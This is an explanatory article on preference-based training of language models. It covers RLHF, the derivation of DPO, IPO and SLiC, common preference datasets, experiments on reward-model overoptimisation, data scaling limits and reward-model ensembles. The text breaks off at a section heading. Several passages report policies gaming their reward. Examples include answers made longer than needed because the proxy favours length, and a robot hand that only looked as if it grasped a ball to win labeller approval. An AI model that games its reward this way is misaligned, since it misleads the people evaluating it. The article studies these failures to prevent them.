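# Brittle reward models and dependence on one preference dataset: what the experiments show, and whether DPO-type methods or broader data avoid the failures

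## How preference data trains a language model, with and without a reward model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The text contains errors as well as knowledge, and the model learns to imitate both. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception held by half of all people, which a good assistant should know about but should not assert in half of its answers. Developers therefore add a later stage of training, in which people or other language models compare answers to the same prompt and the model learns to produce the kind of answer they chose. A collection of these comparisons is called a preference dataset. ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3 all went through this kind of training, according to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

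Any such dataset covers only a small part of what users ask, and it reflects the people who labelled it and the models that wrote its answers. In the classic method, developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it. A reward model fitted to one dataset may rank answers badly outside that dataset. A language model trained heavily to raise its reward score may also get worse as the score goes up. Since 2023, several methods have dropped the separate reward model, and the best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Other researchers have pooled many datasets into one. Whether either change prevents these problems depends on details of the training.

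### Training with a reward model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out what became the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They used it to build OpenAI's InstructGPT models from GPT-3.

The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning. Labellers write good answers to prompts (the training set had about 13,000 prompts), and the model learns to imitate them. The resulting model is the starting point of the policy, the usual name for the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A frozen copy serves as the reference policy, which the trained model should not stray too far from.

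Labellers then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt in a second set of about 33,000, so each ranking gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. Most of the answers came from the supervised models, so the reward model learned mainly from their output. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier project on summaries of Reddit posts, had drawn on more sources: the current policy, the initial policy, the original reference summaries and various baselines.

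The reward model is a language model whose last layer is replaced with one that outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models with 6 billion parameters even for a policy with 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

Labels are choices and the reward model outputs scores, so fitting one to the other takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under it, the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

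$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 2. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. That probability would be 50% for a gap of 0, 88% for a gap of 2, and 99.3% for a gap of 5. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scored response and 1.31 if they chose the other.

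This formula uses only the difference in score between answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so a raw score means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues choose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations average zero.

In the last step the policy answers prompts that carry no labels, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. The goal, for a prompt x and an answer y, is

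$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. In practice, trainers subtract β times this log ratio from each answer's score. With β at 0.1, an answer that is ten times likelier under the policy than under the reference policy loses 0.23 points. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues added their penalty specifically to reduce overoptimisation of the reward model, so the danger was familiar by 2022.

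A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training of the policy. It draws n answers from a fixed policy and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger n means a more intensive search for a high score. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) ran one version as a knockout tournament, in which a ranking model compared eight sampled summaries two at a time until one was left.

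### Deriving DPO

PPO is cumbersome because it needs four models in memory at once, while DPO needs two (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). DPO needs fewer because it solves part of the problem analytically.

The objective above has an exact solution. For any reward r, the best policy is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

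The optimal policy's probability for each answer is the reference policy's probability multiplied by exp(score/β), then rescaled by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) includes a short proof. The objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and this distribution, so it is highest when the two are identical and the divergence is zero.

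For a language model Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, far too many to compute. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and the awkward last term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues then put what remains into the ordinary reward-model loss. With y_w for the preferred answer, y_l for the other, and σ(z) short for 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the loss for one pair is

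$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) replaces the reward model's score. Anyone who has both the trained policy and the reference policy can compute this implicit reward for any answer.

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, with true scores of 1 and 0. The reference policy makes them equally likely, and β is 0.5. The best policy weights them e² to 1, so it chooses A 88% of the time. Its implicit rewards are 0.28 for A and −0.72 for B. These differ from the true scores, but the gap between them is still exactly 1, and Bradley-Terry depends only on the gap.

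Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks wrongly. The procedure is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed list of pairs.

### How IPO and SLiC change the loss

Two other methods share most of this machinery. IPO (identity preference optimisation) comes from Azar and colleagues and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) from Zhao and colleagues. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, show that the three can share one form. Let z be the gap in implicit reward between the preferred answer and the other. The methods then differ only in the function they apply to z:

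| Method | Loss | at z = 0 | at z = 1 | at z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes it. SLiC's loss is flat beyond a gap of 1, so widening the gap further doesn't reduce the loss. IPO's loss rises again past 1, so training pushes larger gaps back toward 1.

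Azar and colleagues designed IPO around a weakness they saw in DPO. Suppose everyone prefers A to B. Bradley-Terry can match a 100% preference only with an infinite gap, so the optimal DPO policy never produces B, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty has stopped working. Nor does this require real unanimity. If 80% of people would prefer A but the dataset holds only a few labels for that pair, all of them may well favour A. Under IPO, β keeps its grip. If the reference policy makes A and B equally likely, the loss in the table leads to a policy that chooses A 73% of the time when β is 1, and 55% when β is 5. (Azar and colleagues' own formula sets the target gap at half this size, which only rescales β.)

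They also argue that the best-fitting scores for such one-sided labels are infinite in RLHF too, but that a real reward model does not reach them, and this imperfect fit helps keep the policy close to the reference. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so if they are right, it lacks this unintended safeguard.

The original SLiC, by Zhao and colleagues, compared the raw log-probabilities of the two answers, without a reference policy, and added a second term that rewards the model for keeping a chosen target text likely. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Liu and colleagues soon normalised the probabilities by those of the reference policy, which gives the loss in the table. In later comparisons, "SLiC" usually refers to this normalised version.

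None of the table's three losses includes the KL penalty as a separate term. Tang and colleagues point out that these losses restrain the policy on the answers in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence is an average over answers the current policy generates. The two quantities can therefore differ.

### Three claims about DPO

Three claims about DPO are easy to confuse: that it needs no separate reward model, that it uses no on-policy data, and that it does not depend on the preference dataset.

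DPO needs no separate reward model, but it still has an implicit reward, in the form derived above. This is why Rafailov and colleagues subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". One can test that reward on new pairs in the same way as an explicit reward model.

Standard DPO also uses no on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the policy during its training. In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, developers sample pairs from the reference policy once, collect labels, and train on that fixed set. They expected many users to prefer reusing a public dataset, whose answers may come from another model. If that model is not available, they advise first fine-tuning the reference policy on the preferred answers to reduce the mismatch. DPO's derivation does not require a fixed dataset, and Xiao and colleagues review online and iterative versions that collect fresh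 answers as training proceeds. A method can also use a reward model without on-policy data. One variant of SLiC-HF trains a ranking or reward model, uses it to label new samples from the fine-tuned model, and then applies the SLiC loss without reinforcement learning. The use of a reward model and the use of fresh answers are therefore separate choices, and a plain comparison of DPO with PPO changes both at once.

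DPO depends on the preference dataset because its loss is an average over the same pairs that would have trained the reward model. Azar and colleagues prove that, when a best-fitting reward exists, RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy. At that ideal optimum, any bias in the labels affects the policy under either method.

RLHF relies on the reward model to generalise from the collected answers to new ones that the policy produces. Azar and colleagues describe DPO as bypassing that approximation, and it is true that no reward model has to score unfamiliar answers during DPO training, which may contribute to the confusion. But the finished policy still has to respond to prompts that no pair covered, and it still gives some probability to answers that nobody compared. An example in the appendix to Azar and colleagues' paper shows how little the data may settle. The reference policy spreads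 its probability evenly over three answers, and the dataset compares only the first two. The loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but does not constrain the third, so a policy that gives the third answer 1% and a policy that gives it 98% can fit the data equally well. The example uses IPO, but DPO's loss depends on the same ratio. Nearly all the answers a language model could give are, like the third one, never compared.

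### The datasets

The data matters under either method, so the entries below describe what the common datasets contain. The sizes are those that Ivison and colleagues report for the versions they used, unless an entry gives another source.

- TL;DR consists of Reddit posts with summaries: about 117,000 training examples for supervised fine-tuning and 64,000 human comparisons of summaries from several models, by the figures in SLiC-HF.
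- HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, holds about 159,000 human comparisons of an assistant's replies, which labellers judged for helpfulness or harmlessness.
- Chatbot Arena gathers votes from volunteers who put a question to two chatbots and pick the better reply; without ties and longer conversations, the 2023 release has 20,465 comparisons and the 2024 release 34,269.
- SHP and its larger successor SHP-2 infer preferences from votes on public forums, so that a highly upvoted reply counts as better than a less popular one; Ivison and colleagues drew 500,000 pairs from SHP-2.
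- HelpSteer has human scores for separate qualities of each answer, and averaging them (with verbosity left out) yields 9,270 pairs.
- UltraFeedback is synthetic: language models wrote the answers and another model scored them aspect by aspect, for 60,908 pairs.
- Nectar, also synthetic, has 180,099 pairs built from a language model's rankings.

A label therefore means different things in different datasets. It may record a contractor's judgment based on written instructions, a volunteer's own preference, a forum's upvotes or another model's scores.

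### Two failures and how researchers measure them

A reward, explicit or implicit, transfers poorly when it fails to rank answers well outside its training data. The standard measure is ranking accuracy on another dataset, which is the share of pairs in which the answer the labellers preferred also gets the higher reward. Random guessing scores 50%. A perfect score is not a sensible target because people disagree; the labellers who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, according to Ouyang and colleagues. For a DPO policy, one compares the implicit rewards of the two answers. β does not affect this comparison, because multiplying both rewards by the same positive constant cannot change their order.

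Low accuracy can result from distribution shift, meaning prompts or answers unlike those in training, or from labellers with different preferences, and accuracy alone does not show which. Accuracy also counts every pair equally, so a reward model can order most ordinary pairs correctly and still give its highest score to a bad answer. This matters because best-of-n and PPO both search for the highest scores.

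That search can end in overoptimisation, where further training raises the learned score, or the fit to the preference data, while true quality falls. To detect it, researchers need a better judgement of quality than the score being optimised. They call this judgement the gold reward and the optimised score the proxy reward. They plot the gold reward against the KL divergence from the reference policy, with one point for each training run or saved checkpoint. A smaller β, longer training or a larger n usually increases the divergence. If the curve rises and then falls, the policy has overoptimised.

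DPO, IPO and SLiC have no separate proxy reward to plot. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) instead plots how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset. GPT-4 can also misjudge summaries, so a fall in that rate may not mean the summaries got worse. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing one model to define true quality and using it to label all the training data.

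## Optimising against a reward model when the true score is known

To plot a gold curve, researchers need judgements of true quality at every stage of training, averaged over many prompts, for every reward model they study. Paying people for that many judgements is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project to judge true quality instead. They trained much smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised policies against those. Because the large model could score answers cheaply, they could follow true quality well past the point where it began to fall.

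Every model in the experiment came from the GPT-3 family. The policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the InstructGPT demonstrations and then wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt. The answer with the higher gold score always counted as the preferred one. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which Gao and colleagues kept 10,000 for validation. The proxy reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. (Two even smaller ones did little better than chance, and they excluded them.)

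"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" optimised against each proxy reward model by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning with PPO. It set the KL penalty to zero in all but one group of PPO runs. It also shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

One prompt in the paper asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the sample with the highest proxy score out of ten was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The highest out of a hundred was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The highest out of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, which had a higher gold score than "A sponge". Results for single prompts vary erratically, and a clear pattern appears only in averages over many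 prompts.

### The two fitted curves

For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the starting policy is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A thousand samples give about 5.9 nats and 60,000 give about 10, so each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before true quality started to fall.

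Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that two simple formulas described the average gold score R:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α governs how fast quality rises at first, and β governs how strongly it later falls. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which is also written as β in the training objective.)

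Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β log d − β for RL, so the RL curve peaks when log d = α/β − 1. The last column of the table uses constants invented for illustration, with α = 0.5 for both methods, β = 0.1 for best-of-n and β = 0.2 for RL.

| Method | Peak at d = | Gold score at the peak | Back to the starting score at d = | With the invented constants |
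|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α/2β | α²/4β | α/β | Peak of 0.63 at 6.25 nats; back to zero at 25 nats |
| RL | exp(α/β − 1) | β · exp(α/β − 1) | exp(α/β) | Peak of 0.90 at 20 nats; back to zero at 148 nats |

The best-of-n score peaks at a distance of α/2β, which a caption in the paper mislabels as the maximum score. In this example the peak comes at about 1,400 samples, and losing the whole gain would take some 200 billion. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because further training steps keep moving the policy.

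Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted new results well up to n = 60,000. Their RL formula is less reliable near the start, where its slope becomes infinite, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores under either method. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later fitted the RL formula to results from DPO, IPO and SLiC.

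In these runs, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same deterioration. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, which adds divergence without changing either score. PPO and best-of-n at 20 nats have therefore not done equal amounts of optimisation. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although RL eventually reached a higher peak gold score.

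### Why the gold score falls

The gold score can keep rising under optimisation even when the proxy is imperfect. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. Answers with proxy scores of 4 and 6 then have expected gold scores of 2 and 3. On average, half of any gain in proxy score is noise, but answers with higher proxy scores are still better.

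The observed fall must therefore have another cause, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to distribution shift, which grows as optimisation proceeds. In their hypothetical example, longer answers are always better within the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy keeps making answers longer after the extra length has stopped helping. In other InstructGPT experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

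### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger proxy reward models gave better results. With a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and 90,000 comparisons, β fell smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of proxy size. For RL, one value of α fitted every proxy size, so larger proxies did better only because β was lower. The peak is very sensitive to β. In the invented RL example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.55.

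More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that threshold, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. Four passes over the same small dataset brought no improvement, while one pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better, so the models needed new comparisons, not just more training steps. Larger reward models generally improved faster above the threshold but did not need much less data to reach it, which Gao and colleagues said conflicted with other internal findings. The amount of data affected α and β less regularly than model size did, and they offered no formula for its effect.

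Policy size made less difference than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But the two gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. The larger policy therefore did not seem to exploit the proxy's mistakes any sooner, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

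### The KL penalty worked like stopping early

Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several KL penalty strengths, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score at a given divergence from the starting policy was about the same for every penalty strength. A stronger penalty only made the run level off sooner, and stopping an unpenalised run at that point would have given the same gold score. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened its gap from the gold score.

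A likely explanation is that the penalty applies to every departure from the reference policy, whether the new answer is better or only scores better on the proxy. It can limit how far the policy moves along the curve, but it can't raise the curve by correcting the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues were cautious about this result because they had evidence that it could depend heavily on training settings. They also could not explain why PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty.

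In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found a similar trade-off with open models. Raising the penalty weight to 0.2 eliminated overoptimisation of a single reward model but significantly lowered the gold score.

In theory, whether a KL penalty can work depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analysed a proxy that equals true quality plus an error. If the errors are light-tailed (very large ones are exponentially rare) and independent of quality, loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can gain an enormous proxy score with almost no KL divergence from the original model and no improvement in true quality. For example, suppose one in a trillion of the original model's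 answers has a proxy score of at least 10,000. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises its average score by about 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light ones. They also searched for token sequences that would get extreme scores from the larger model. Using the best sequence they found in 1% of answers would have increased the KL divergence by more than 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. The extreme failure therefore looks unlikely for those models. But they also expected independence to fail in practice. The length example shows how it could, since the reward model's error grows with a feature that the policy can easily increase.

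### How much improvement a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the attainable gain depends on the amount of preference data. Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed an answer. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best attainable gain in gold reward grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The smaller of the KL budget K and roughly log M, where M is the amount of data, limits how much optimisation can achieve. A larger KL budget therefore helps when data is plentiful, but once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation can achieve nothing more without more data.

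They derive this from a simplified model. Each possible answer has an independent gold reward, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Any given answer is suitable for any given prompt with probability p. The starting policy knows nothing about rewards, so it earns μ on average, while the trained policy may use the M comparisons in any way it likes. Its gain Δ over the starting policy can then be no larger than

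$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the KL budget, it uses a general inequality: if P and Q are two probability distributions, the average of any quantity f under P is at most the KL divergence of P from Q plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under Q. Let P describe the trained policy and Q the starting policy, and let f be t(R − μ), where R is the chosen answer's reward and t is any positive number. Under the starting policy R is normal, so the last term is at most t²σ²/2. This gives

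$$t\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve begins as the same straight line in d.

The data limit the possible gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The dataset contains no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those earns μ on average. A policy can do better only by choosing among compared answers that suit the prompt, of which there are at most 2pM on average. Even if it always found the best of them, its gain would be the expected maximum of about 2pM normal draws, which grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Formally, if Z is the gain from the best available answer, the average of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and choosing the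 best t, as before, gives an upper bound of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on the average gain.

With σ = 1, p = 1% and M = 100,000 comparisons, ln(1 + 2pM) = ln 2,001 ≈ 7.6. No method can therefore gain more than 3.9 standard deviations, and a KL budget above 7.6 nats cannot raise that limit.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come within a constant factor of the ceiling. Their construction compares every pair within a small group of answers, then picks the best one available. 500,000 comparisons are enough to rank 1,000 answers this way. The same rate holds when labels are noisy, if there are enough comparisons to average out the noise.

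Collecting more comparisons raises the ceiling slowly. To leading order, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by a factor of √2, or about 41%, because the natural logarithm of a million is twice that of a thousand. Another 41% would require a trillion comparisons. The full formula also contains p, and with p = 1% the step from a thousand to a million raises the ceiling by 80%, because a thousand comparisons then include only about 20 answers suitable for any one prompt.

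The law gives an upper limit on gold reward and does not predict the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. In the construction, the proxy score is each answer's expected gold reward given the data, so raising the proxy score never lowers gold reward on average. Real reward models make systematic mistakes about unfamiliar answers, and a policy trained against one can end up well below the limit.

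### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Another Qwen3 model generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 user prompts, which the researchers paired into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. They found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n for each proxy, then repeated the analysis with a reweighting of the sampled answers that approximates the ideal result of KL-penalised RL.

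When the labels had no noise, a straight line in √(log M) explained 97.0% to 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score across all three proxy sizes and both methods. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse, explaining 57% and 80% of the variation for the smallest proxy with best-of-n. The advantage of √(log M) over log M is much less clear. The two fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy (99.2% and 99.0%), and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies without noise, √(log M) fitted better.

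The experiments strongly support the claim that returns to data diminish steeply, and give weaker support to the exact formula. The fitted lines have a free intercept, so they don't confirm the 41% figure, and a million comparisons is outside the range tested. Each increase in M added new prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the quantity and variety of the data grew together. Someone collecting more labels on the same few prompts might see even smaller returns. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training as future work.

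### What a synthetic gold model leaves out

Human labellers are less consistent than Gao and colleagues' gold model, whose labels never contradicted each other. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports agreement rates from about 85% down to about 65%. The rates were lowest for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, which were between two varied samples from a single trained policy. Correcting a policy during training requires comparisons of this kind.

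Later experiments added noise to the labels. Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels in a setup with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Overoptimisation appeared with and without the flipped labels. Aouad and colleagues made errors more likely when the two gold scores were close, which changed about a third of their labels. The peak gold score still followed the predicted trend, with fits between 94.7% and 96.3%. But both kinds of noise are random, and more data can average out random noise. If one group of labellers consistently prefers caution and another prefers directness, no single gold score represents both groups, and collecting more labels won't remove the disagreement.

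Errors that the gold and proxy models share are harder to deal with because they don't show up in the results. If both models overrate confident-sounding answers, a policy that becomes more confident and less accurate will score higher on both and appear to have improved. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that correlation between reward models might limit how well their results apply to real settings, and all their models shared the GPT-3 architecture. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) adds to this concern by comparing reward models built on Llama and Gemma and tracing differences in the values they reward to the pretrained models. The differences persisted in new reward models trained on equal amounts of preference data from the same source.

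Using a gold model from a different developer, as Aouad and colleagues did, should reduce the overlap but not remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers on public benchmarks. When two models both got a question wrong on one of these benchmarks, HELM, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, at least about double the baseline rates. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models. These results are for test questions, not reward scores, but they suggest that a stronger gold model may not be more independent. Shared errors would make overoptimisation look milder in synthetic experiments than it is with people as judges.

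Human labels can themselves be wrong about what people want. Gao and colleagues called this the main limitation of their work, and gave the example of a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A labeller watching the video approves, and a reward model that reproduced the labeller's judgement perfectly would also give the behaviour a high score.

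## Reward models trained on the same data that disagree on new answers

A policy trained against one reward model learns to exploit that model's particular mistakes. If other reward models trained on the same comparisons make different mistakes, a developer could cancel many of the errors by combining the models' scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues measured how much such models differ and how much combining them helps in *Helping or Herding?* (2023).

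### Twenty-five reward models for each task

The researchers pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of general text each copy learned from. The researchers then fine-tuned every copy five times on the same labels, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

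For two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR) and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the reward models learned from human comparisons. For the third, summarising news articles without adding unsupported claims, they learned from individual examples labelled for whether one text follows from another.

The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data from their own dataset. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation across models.

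| Parameters | TL;DR | Helpfulness | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

Their choices among newly sampled answers differed much more. On TL;DR, two 3-billion-parameter models with different pretraining seeds preferred the same summary from a pair 78% of the time. They picked the same summary from a set of 16 40% of the time, and from a set of 64 26% of the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed on 43% of the choices from 64.

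The scores show the same pattern. These models gave a randomly sampled summary 0.67 on average. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its pick 2.88, models with the same pretraining seed gave it 2.63, and models with a different seed gave it 2.35. Some drop from 2.88 is inevitable, because picking the highest score favors summaries that the model overrates. But the gap between 2.63 and 2.35 depends only on pretraining, so models with the same pretraining must share some of their errors. A similar gap appeared at all three sizes.

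Pairs of reward models also disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on, especially under a weak KL penalty and when the two models had different pretraining seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this by sampling five summaries per prompt from the policy every 2,000 steps and comparing how the reward models ranked them.

### Underspecification

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these results to underspecification, which means that a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind but behave differently on other data. In Gao and colleagues' example, longer answers are always better within the training data, so a model that scores quality, one that scores length and any mixture of the two will all label every held-out pair correctly. They disagree only when a policy writes a long, bad answer. The dataset fits all of these rules equally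 well, so which one a model learns depends on things like the initial weights and the order of the examples. Ruling out the length-based rules would take pairs in which the longer answer is worse, and adding more pairs of the same kind would not help.

Held-out results are a poor guide to which reward model is safe to optimise against. Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The one with the worst validation loss did not overoptimise under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did.

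### Combining the scores

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores by a fixed rule. In the invented example below, five models score three answers to one prompt. Answer A is good. Answer B is off topic, but one model scores it far too high. Answer C is a padded list that all five models score too high.

| Answer | True score | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
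|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 0.8, 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| B | −1.0 | 3.0, −1.0, −0.8, −1.2, −1.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −1.80 |
| C | −1.0 | 1.8, 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.86 |

A policy trained only against the first model would learn to write B. All four rules rank A above B, so the ensemble removes that error. The mean is the least robust of the four. If the first model had given B a score of 10, B's mean would be 1.2, which would rank it above A, but its median and minimum would not change. The minimum is vulnerable to the opposite error, since a low score from one model is enough to reject a good answer.

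None of the rules helps with C. If every member overrates an answer by three points, the mean, the median and the minimum all rise by three points. The spread does not change, so a penalty for disagreement does not correct the error.

The rules are more closely related than they look. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of them from one expression, in which β is the strength of the KL penalty and the average runs over the members' scores:

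$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\left(\text{average of } e^{-r/\beta}\right)$$

This formula gives the mean of the scores when β is very large and the minimum when β is close to zero. In between, it gives roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, provided the scores do not differ too much. For answer B with β = 1, it gives −0.79. This formula does not correct an error shared by all the reward models either.

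Taking the median or minimum also requires the models' scores to share a zero point, which Bradley-Terry training does not set. Without one, a model whose scores were all low would always give the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty on the square of the summed scores in each pair, which keeps the scores centred near zero.

### Why pretraining seeds mattered more

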